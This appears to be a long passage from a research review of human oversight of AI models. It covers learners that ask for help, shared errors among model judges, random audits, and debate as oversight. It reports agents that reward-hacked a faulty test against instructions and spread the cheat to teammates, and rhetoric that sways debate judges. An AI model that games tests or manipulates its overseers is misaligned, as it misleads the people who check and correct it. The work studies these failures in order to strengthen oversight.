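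For a finite set of hypotheses and noise-free answers, the learner can say "I don't know" exactly when CAL would query. Each answer it receives then eliminates at least one hypothesis. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar owner trying to predict whether a fight will break out. One regular starts a fight whenever present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. With ten regulars there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the owner says "I don't know" at most 89 times. Memorizing the outcome for every possible group could take 1,024 nights.

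A learner that never guesses may need many labels. CAL needs about 14 to find a cut-off among 1,000 positions if the numbers arrive at random. If an adversary presents them in order from one end, each answer eliminates only one position and CAL has to ask 999 times. For a rule that outputs "yes" only if certain features are all present, with 40 possible features, a learner that is allowed to guess makes at most 41 mistakes, while one that must never guess can need on the order of a million answers.

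jessicat (2016), in *Reliable prediction*, proposes this framework for predicting human answers when a single mistake could be catastrophic. The page adds that it is hard to prove a limit on the number of questions for anything more complicated than a small set of experts or linear predictors.

### Objections to the imitator

All the guarantees require the learner's set to include the correct model of the human. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is often unrealistic, because a computer model will never match a person exactly. They suggest that a good approximation may be enough if it also makes bad events unlikely, but they don't prove this.

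The set of models could include every program that runs in linear time, with shorter programs getting a higher prior. But a program 1,000 bits long would then have a prior of around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which makes the bound on queries useless.

Breadth also makes the posterior impractical to calculate. Because the programs have a time limit, the imitator is computable in principle, but no real machine could run it. Bengio and colleagues add that the top set is much harder to approximate than the posterior. They suggest training a neural network to estimate the posterior, but leave open how to correct for its errors.

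A small ensemble is a practical substitute. Cohen and colleagues describe an experiment by Menda and colleagues in which the demonstrator took over when an ensemble of imitators disagreed enough, which made the system more robust. But the theorems don't cover such an ensemble, and its members may share errors.

Cohen and colleagues suggest reducing the number of queries by having the human act for a while before the learner takes over. If each step rules out half of the remaining wrong models, weighted by probability, 20 steps raise the correct model's probability from one in a million to about one half. This won't help if each wrong model differs from the human only once, each at a different moment, because each step then rules out just one model.

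The human also has to be ready when the learner asks. A driver who has stopped paying attention can't take over a car instantly. One proposal is to alert the driver a few steps ahead, so they are already acting as if in control at the handover.

The most serious worry is a model that predicts the human perfectly for years and then gives a disastrous action a high probability. Past data can't expose such a model, so the learner has to detect disagreement before it acts. If the correct model is in the top set and gives the disastrous action zero probability, the learner cannot take that action without asking the human. When the human then chooses an action to which the bad model gave 1% and the correct model gave 100%, their relative odds shift 100-fold toward the correct model. But if every model in the top set gives the disastrous action a high probability, the learner can take it without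 asking.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) respond to six arguments that advanced imitators of humans could cause human extinction, and conclude that all six are flawed. One is the argument from deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later.

### Later methods that ask for help

Bengio and colleagues use the same top set to block actions chosen by another system. Their guardrail rejects an action if any theory in the top set gives it a probability of harm above a chosen limit. They tested it on a game with ten options, in which a reward above a certain level caused an explosion and ended the game. With a very small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. At values in between, it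 performed much like a simpler guardrail that averaged all the theories' predictions.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) don't calculate a posterior. Instead, they assume that an action a human mentor takes in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. They prove that even then, in the worst case, a learner must either keep asking or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behavior follows a rule from a set that is simple enough to learn, the rate of asking and the extra risk compared with the mentor can both approach zero, but the learner still has to know that set.

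*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to a learner that must also earn rewards in settings where some mistakes are permanent. The learner's average shortfall relative to the mentor approaches zero, but the guaranteed rate of improvement can be very slow. If ten numbers describe each situation, halving the bound on the shortfall takes about four million times as many steps.

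*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that also seeks rewards. Its actual rewards are between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for a large loss, −L. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. A mentor takes over when the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below. If L is 1,000, a 0.2% chance of permanent losses is enough for the mentor to take over.

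Ebtekar and Cohen's limit on these safety handovers grows only with the logarithm of 1/w, where w is now the prior probability of the correct model of the environment. The agent also needs occasional handovers to learn what its mentors can do. If L is large enough, the agent never causes an event that a short program can recognize unless a mentor has caused it before. But the agent is not computable, avoids even harmless new actions, and might build a successor that lacks the safeguard.

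Current AI agents built on language models need a simpler rule for when to ask. The 2026 survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* describes one in which an agent defers to an expert when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of the query. For example, an agent with a 2% chance of a $5,000 mistake has an expected loss of $100. If an expert has a 0.5% chance of the same mistake and charges $50, the total is $75, so the agent should ask. This rule depends on the agent estimating its own risk correctly, whereas the imitator's rule doesn't require an estimate of the damage a mistake would do.

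Language models may also fail to ask when they can recognize that they should. *DelegationBench* (2026) tested models on 156 scenarios by having them judge proposed actions and having them act. Every model stopped to ask the user less often when acting than when judging.

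## Errors that reviewing disagreements leaves unseen

People who review only the items on which models disagree never see the items on which all the models give the same wrong answer. *ReviewMap* (Na and Kim, 2026) provides data for counting these shared errors. The study sorted comments from peer reviews of machine learning papers into two main types, those that check a paper's claims or methods and those that judge the value of its contribution. Five people labeled all 470 comments in a development set without seeing the models' answers, and their most common answer served as the reference. A panel of three open-weight models labeled the same comments, as did a panel of three leading commercial models.

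| | Open-weight panel | Commercial panel |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on which the panel split | 69 | 40 |
| Mismatches with the human reference | 47 | 40 |
| Mismatches among split comments | 30 | 17 |
| Mismatches among unanimous comments | 17 of 401 | 23 of 430 |

A team that used the open-weight panel and reviewed only its disagreements would read 15% of the comments and catch 64% of the mismatches. The error rate among the unanimous comments would remain at 4.2%. The commercial panel made fewer errors, but reviewing its disagreements would catch only 43% of them, so more errors would remain than with the open-weight panel.

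The gap between 17 and 23 is small, and the comments come from only 12 papers. The reference is also imperfect, since all five people agreed on only 352 comments. But many of the models' errors are in the same direction, so they don't cancel out when someone counts labels. Each panel found 75 value judgments, while the human reference has 51. Na and Kim used the open-weight panel to label another 17,654 comments. The panel classed 17.4% of them as value judgments, and Na and Kim warn that this share may be too high.

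### Cheaper review that catches less

Suppose two models answer 10,000 yes-or-no questions and each is wrong on 5% of them. The table compares the case where their errors are independent with the case where half of each model's errors are shared.

| | Independent errors | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements to review | 950 | 500 |
| Shared errors | 25 | 250 |
| Share of each model's errors caught | 95% | 50% |
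| Error rate among agreed items | 0.3% | 2.6% |

In the second case, the review takes about half as much work and leaves ten times as many errors. The results wouldn't reveal this. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is wrong, so in both cases reviewers find an error in every disagreement. The team would notice only that the models disagree less, which could look like progress.

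Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the rate of shared errors. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1−p₁) p₂(1−p₂)).

When both models have the same error rate p, each repeats a fraction p + ρ(1−p) of the other's errors. In the example, the models share half their errors, so ρ is 0.47. If p is small, ρ is close to the fraction of errors that a review of disagreements misses.

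### How often capable models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after the analysis accounted for whether they came from the same company.

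Accurate models agree often simply because they are usually right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors were independent. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore use a version of κ that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

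One study divided 130 models into five levels of capability and compared models from different developers within each level. The mistakes of more capable models were more alike, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. Both studies relied mainly on multiple-choice questions, where many models can choose the same plausible wrong option.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models judged which of two answers was better. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Five open-weight models were right only 66% of the time on average, with an error correlation of 0.20.

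By the formula above, each leading model repeats about 60% of another's errors, compared with 47% for the open-weight models. But the leading models make far fewer errors, so two of them share an error on only about 5% of items, compared with 16% for two open-weight models. More capable models therefore leave fewer errors unseen, but reviewing their disagreements finds a smaller share of their errors.

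Wrong labels could explain part of the correlation between judges' errors. When a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the judges seem to share an error. If 4% of the labels were wrong and each judge made independent errors on another 4% of items, this alone would produce a correlation of about 0.46. But wrong labels are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 between the errors in models' text answers on a set of simple factual statements with almost no labeling mistakes.

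Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The majority answer of 100 people served as the reference for each of 1,000 items. With an average error correlation ρ, k judges provide about as much information as

k / (1 + (k−1)ρ)

independent ones. Here ρ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6.

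The judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of those, or 9%. Reviewing all the other items would catch about 90% of the majority vote's errors but would mean reading 68% of the data set. Both figures are probably higher than usual, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree.

Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole panel fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 67 models all missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, about twice as many as the pairwise correlations predicted. But the answers were numerical, so the models may have given different wrong answers, and a review of disagreements would still flag those problems.

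### Choosing a second model

A second model can detect the first model's errors without being stronger. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one model answer a question and measured the probability a second model gave that answer. In one example, the first model wrongly answered that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and the second gave "1942" a low probability.

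On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the second model gave a wrong answer from the first model a lower probability than a right one 73% of the time on average. The first model's own uncertainty was higher for the wrong answer 59% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The second model's advantage in accuracy made no clear difference, and the best results came from pairs of models of similar size but from different families.

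The MMLU result didn't hold on other tests. On TriviaQA, which asks open-ended factual questions, pairs with a large gap in accuracy averaged 78% and pairs with a small gap averaged 59%. One pair with nearly equal accuracy scored 42%, worse than chance. Gorbett and Jana suggest that models of similar ability may lack the same facts. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, the average was only 62%, with no clear trend. None of the models had more than eight billion parameters, so the MMLU result may not apply to leading models, whose errors seem to overlap more.

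Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by a Claude model. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%, which still left more than two-fifths undetected. The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the benefit may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from its being a different model.

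Choosing models from different families may help less than teams expect. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity to read their verdicts on true and false claims. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is because the formula's first term, p₁p₂, depends only on the error rates and accounted for about half of the shared errors. Hossain and colleagues likewise found that errors were about as strongly correlated among leading models from different companies as among three Gemini models.

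Mixing strong and weak models reduced the correlation much more, to an average of 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one. The next table uses the formula to estimate the effect for a leading judge that makes 80 errors in 1,000 items.

| Second judge | Disagreements to review | First judge's errors caught | Errors caught by random review of as many items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 65 | 32 | 5 |
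| An open-weight model | 348 | 44 | 28 |

The weaker model exposes more of the leading judge's errors, but most of the disagreements come from the weaker model's mistakes. People would have to review more than five times as many items to catch 12 more errors.

### Models that see each other's answers

Models that see each other's answers while they work can also come to share errors. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass this test. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. When the team's shared record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too.

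Two agents working separately would both cheat about 0.5% of the time. If the second were shown the first's accepted cheats, both would cheat 6.6% of the time. Someone comparing their work would find that they agreed, but the second would have cheated mostly because it saw the first one cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An AI reviewer that rejected nearly every cheat didn't stop the spread, since 34% of the agents still cheated after seeing a rejected cheat.

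The effect depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Cheating differs from an honest mistake, and Vaid didn't test panels that label data. Still, the results are a good reason to collect each model's answer before it sees the others', preferably in a new session. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem 70% of the time if they continued the same conversation. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% among agents whose first problem came with an empty record.

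### Looking for shared errors without labels

Models sometimes contradict themselves, which can reveal a shared error without human labels. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two models answer "yes" to both questions, they share an error, whichever statement is true. After a correction for the models' tendency to say "yes", this check detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in text answers on three of the data sets.

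The check misses an error when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers are still consistent. Models trained to answer such pairs consistently make mostly this kind of error, so the check misses most of their errors.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can measure the error they all share. Suppose every judge gives long answers one point too many. The scores would be the same if long answers really were one point better and the judges had no shared error. Only information from outside the panel, such as a human label or an exact test, can distinguish the two cases.

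A small number of outside labels can help people find errors among the items the models agree on. Gorbett and colleagues trained a classifier on the models' internal activity to predict which jointly accepted claims were false. Among the 10% of claims it ranked as most suspicious, 31% to 48% were false, depending on the data set, compared with 5% to 18% of claims chosen at random. But it ranked claims much less accurately on data sets it had not trained on, so a team that relied on it could miss new kinds of error.

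### Auditing a random sample of agreed items

The most direct remedy is to have people check a random sample of the items on which the models agree. If the models were wrong on 1% of these items, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. Finding no errors in 300 items therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%. If the sample contains one error, it must include about 470 items to support the same conclusion.

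In the example with 10,000 questions, an audit of 300 agreed items would find about eight errors if the models shared half their mistakes. If their errors were independent, it would find about one on average, and none 44% of the time. The audit therefore gives evidence of how often the models make the same mistakes, which the disagreements can't. For lexEN, a random sample of 300 of the 4,554 labels that no lexicographer reviewed would have given a useful estimate of their error rate.

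An audit measures shared errors but corrects few of them. If it finds eight errors in 300 items, then at that rate more than 240 remain in the other 9,200. The team can use the eight to look for a pattern, fix the instructions or decide whether to review more items. An audit that finds no errors can still miss a small group of items that the models always get wrong. If such items make up 0.5% of the agreed items, a random sample of 300 has a 22% chance of containing none of them. If mistakes in some rare group would be especially harmful, the team should audit that group separately.

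Auditors' mistakes matter more when model errors are rare. If auditors are wrong on 5% of yes-or-no items, they will report about 15 errors in 300 even if the models made none. Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in the reference looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges. They propose using two references whose errors are independent. In practice, a second person could recheck every apparent error without knowing the first verdict or the models' answer.

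*AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about audio, includes an audit of this kind. Two language models marked errors in step-by-step solutions, and people spot-checked solutions on which the models fully agreed. Two human annotators agreed with each other on the positions of errors more than 95% of the time, which the paper treats as a sign that the models' agreement was reliable. The annotators' agreement with each other shows that the task is clear, but an audit has to report how often they agreed with the models to show that the models were right.

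### Combining targeted and random review

A team with a fixed number of reviews has to divide them between disagreements and agreed items. The best division depends on whether the team mainly wants to correct errors or to measure how many there are. The table below shows three ways to divide 800 reviews in the example where the models share half their errors. The last column gives the standard error of the estimated error rate for one model, whose true error rate is 5%.

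| Disagreements reviewed | Agreed items reviewed | That model's errors found | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (random choice) | 760 | 40 | 0.74 |
| 500 (all of them) | 300 | 258 | 0.86 |
| 113 | 687 | 75 | 0.60 |

Reviewing every disagreement finds by far the most errors but gives the least precise estimate. The remaining uncertainty is all in the agreed items, and the team reviews only 300 of those. The third plan gives the most precise estimate because it divides the reviews by each group's size and how much its answers vary.

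Importance weighting keeps the estimate unbiased under all three plans. In the second plan, each item the models agreed on had a 3.2% chance of review, so an error found among those items counts as about 32 errors. Dividing the 258 errors by the 800 reviews without weighting would give an error rate of 32% instead of 5%.

The chance of review can also vary from item to item. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) collects more labels where a model is uncertain and relies on the model's predictions where it is confident, while keeping confidence intervals valid. Zrnic and Candès report that this needs far fewer labels to reach the same precision than methods that don't adapt the choice of items. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to statistics that compare items, such as an average over all pairs.

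These methods work well only if the uncertainty scores reflect where the model is actually wrong. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor scores can make estimates very noisy and confidence intervals wide, and proposes a more robust way to sample. Shared errors are a difficult case because a score based on disagreement gives them the lowest priority. If an agreed item with a 0.1% chance of review is reviewed and found wrong, it counts as 1,000 errors, which adds ten percentage points to an error rate estimated over 10,000 items. Giving every agreed item at least a 3% chance of review limits the effect of one error to about a third of a percentage point, and requires roughly 285 reviews for the 9,500 agreed items in the example.

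## Whether experts can settle disputes between stronger models

Reviewing disagreements and auditing agreed items both rely on a person who can recognize the right answer. When two models answer a yes-or-no question differently, one must be wrong, but an expert's verdict helps only if the expert can tell which. As models surpass experts, they will agree on most questions that experts find easy, so experts' verdicts may be least reliable on the disputes that remain.

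Suppose the stronger of two models is right in 65% of their disputes, and an expert whose errors are independent of theirs is right in 60%. When the expert sides with the weaker model, the chance that the stronger one is right falls from 65% to 55%. The team should still believe the stronger model, so the expert's verdict never changes the team's answer. An expert who was right 75% of the time would lower that chance to 38%, and the team should then follow the expert. The verdict can change the team's answer only if the expert is right about these disputes more often than the stronger model is.

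People still met this condition in a test at Google DeepMind. For *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) sampled a fact-checking model 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences from chatbot answers. The model's most common verdict was right 87.7% of the time, and the crowd workers' majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where at most 62% of the model's samples agreed, the crowd workers were right 71.3% of the time and the model only 60.5%. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

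### Letting the models resolve the dispute

Another option is to have the models try to agree before a judge decides. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested this on 620 multiple-choice questions that had divided two models, called consultants. In nearly every case one of the two was right. The questions came from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, three tests of expert knowledge. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, and no people took part. The protocol repeats three steps:

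1. Each consultant reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the premise or inference on which the dispute turns.
2. Each updates its confidence and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's.
3. Each writes a new argument.

The discussion ends when the consultants agree or after five turns, and the judge reads it and answers the question. Jiang and colleagues compared this with debate, in which the consultants had to defend their first answers for five rounds, and with double consultancy, in which each argued its case without seeing the other's. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the tests and judges.

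| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Double consultancy | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Stronger consultant's first answer | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of test, judge and consultants. Debate did no better than choosing between the two answers at random. But always accepting the stronger consultant's first answer, which requires no judge, would have done better than both.

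That shortcut works only if one consultant is right more often. Jiang and colleagues therefore also ran the comparison on a subset in which each consultant was right about half the time. On that subset, resolution averaged about 59% and debate 42%, so the discussions brought out information that pointed to the right answer.

Resolution reduced the judge's work because the judge approved almost every answer the consultants agreed on. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the consultants agreed in 607 of 619 completed disputes, and the judge accepted their answer 605 times. More than a third of the judge's final answers were wrong, nearly always because the consultants had agreed on the wrong one. Their stated confidence would have done little to help the judge spot these errors, since they were about as confident when they agreed on a wrong answer as on a right one.

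Resolution's advantage over debate also depended on having a weak judge. With GPT-4o and Claude as consultants, resolution was 6.3 points ahead for the weakest judges, but debate was about three points ahead for stronger ones. An expert who can follow the arguments may therefore learn more from a debate than from a dispute the consultants have already resolved. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the consultants are honest.

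Consensus is riskier among copies of one model. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) instructed panels of seven AI judges to start from opposing beliefs, then had them discuss a question. When all seven were copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8% of the time.

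### Judging an assistant that is usually right

People also struggle to check a model when they know it makes mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two studies with people who mostly had no expertise in the subjects, which put them in roughly the position of an expert facing a stronger model. The two-choice questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. In both studies, the model's own answers were right 75% of the time, and participants knew that it was right most of the time but not always.

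In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after talking with a chatbot. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the chatbot's answer. Half of them had first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but it helped on questions the chatbot got wrong, according to an analysis the researchers hadn't planned. Telling people about a possible £6 bonus made no clear difference.

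In the second study, people had much more time. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help check its answer. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to help a non-expert.

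Online research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. This also happened in a group that could earn $15 for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports existing beliefs. A page that confirms one claim in a model's argument may seem to confirm the conclusion too.

Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main study. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answers lowered scores in the main study, but the result suggests that choosing the right reviewers may matter more than the help they get.

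### Narrowing a dispute to something a person can check

Theoretical results are more optimistic, because a judge may need to check only one step of a long argument. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a protocol in which one debater writes out every step of a computation and the other points to a step that doesn't follow. The judge checks only that step. For a computation with s simple logical steps, the judge has to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) has a similar aim and treats human judgment as an oracle that debates should query as little as possible.

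The guarantee holds only if the argument divides into steps the judge can check without error and the opponent can find the faulty step. An expert who judges 95% of steps correctly may judge fewer than 95% of debates correctly, because a dishonest debater can steer the dispute toward the steps the expert gets wrong.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critics on programming and logic problems whose answers a program can check. One model proposed a solution, a second model criticized or endorsed it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims, for instance by working through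 an input on which the program supposedly failed. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic's opinion to summarize. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement, so one specific objection may be enough.

Models can also supply evidence without a verdict. Jain and colleagues tried nine kinds of AI help on the sentences where their fact-checking model was least sure. Only search results with selected quotations significantly raised individual accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. They helped when the model's own verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the model's reasoning and verdict helped more when the verdict was right but misled people when it was wrong.

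With these quotations, sending the uncertain sentences to people raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%. But the benefit disappeared as the raters gained experience, and showing them the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence then made them less accurate. A team therefore has to keep testing whether the help it gives raters still works.

### When the judge follows the more persuasive side

Debate can help people correct a false belief but may still leave them far from reliable. Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while talking to a single AI adviser didn't improve it. At that accuracy, a verdict on an evenly disputed question provides less than 0.02 bits of information.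 Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

Results for AI judges varied. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's from 72.3% to 47.5%. In *VeRA* (2026), 92.5% of the answers a debate system accepted were right, compared with 55.1% for a single AI judge. However, the debate system used up to 25 model calls per answer instead of one, so some of the gain may come from the extra computing.

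Persuasive writing can shift human verdicts even when the evidence stays the same. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged a debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or a strong first impression. On average, the rewrites shifted verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. The researchers kept only rewrites that changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so typical rhetoric may have less effect.

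People were also right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The order was fixed within each of the four stories, so differences between the stories could explain part of this gap. People who based their explanations on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This doesn't prove that directing people toward physical evidence would make them more accurate, but that would be easy to test.

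Requiring a debater to cite evidence only partly protects the judge from being misled. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which many human errors arose because an adviser obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent can point this out, but a weak judge may believe the opponent too easily. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that an extra rebuttal helped a weakened AI judge, although the second speaker could easily sway the judge.

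### Disputes that an outside check can settle

A program can settle some disputes without an expert. A proof checker, for example, accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. If two models disagree about whether a formal proof is valid, running the checker settles the question, however far the proof is beyond an expert's ability. An expert still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem with a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Physicists still have to judge whether a result that needs such a force answers the question they care about. Liu and colleagues mention the same solution and note that judging new scientific ideas often takes more than checking a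 final answer.

Software tests can settle disputes about code in the same way, but they can be incomplete or wrong, like the faulty test in Vaid's experiments. Experts' time is therefore better spent writing and checking the tests than choosing between two programs by eye.

Predictions about the physical world can be checked with an experiment or a trusted calculation, like the quantum calculations that Smith and colleagues used to settle disagreements among their networks. These checks can be expensive, but when two answers are equally likely, the verdict of an expert who is right 55% of the time provides only 0.007 bits of information. An experiment that settles the question provides a full bit, so it gives more information for the money even at 100 times the price. The expert can help by designing an experiment for which the two models predict different results, and by deciding which disputes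 are important enough to justify one.

### Disputes that rest on judgment

No program or experiment can settle whether an essay is persuasive, or how much benefit of the doubt a moderator owes a user. But some of these disputes contain a factual question that someone can check. If two models disagree about a legal argument because one cites a case that the other labels irrelevant, a lawyer can read the case. The studies by Recchia and by Jain and their colleagues suggest that the lawyer should form an opinion before seeing either model's verdict, and ask for the source itself.

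Disputes about what people value still need a human verdict, even when the models are more capable. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about their own preferences. In these disputes, experts' time is best spent on rulings that can be added to the written rules, as with the tutoring codebook.

The hardest disputes have a right answer but no step the expert can check, and experts should be free to decline them. In the human experiments by Carro and colleagues, judges were right 61% of the time overall, but 75% when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. They were that confident in only 28% of their verdicts. The team could leave declined disputes open, or follow the stronger model where a mistake would do little harm.

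A team can also test whether its experts' verdicts are worth paying for by giving the experts old disputes whose answers are now known. With 100 such disputes, it could estimate the experts' accuracy to within about ten percentage points and compare it with the stronger model's accuracy on the same questions. It would need to repeat the test when it adopted new models, because a new pair of models will disagree about different questions.
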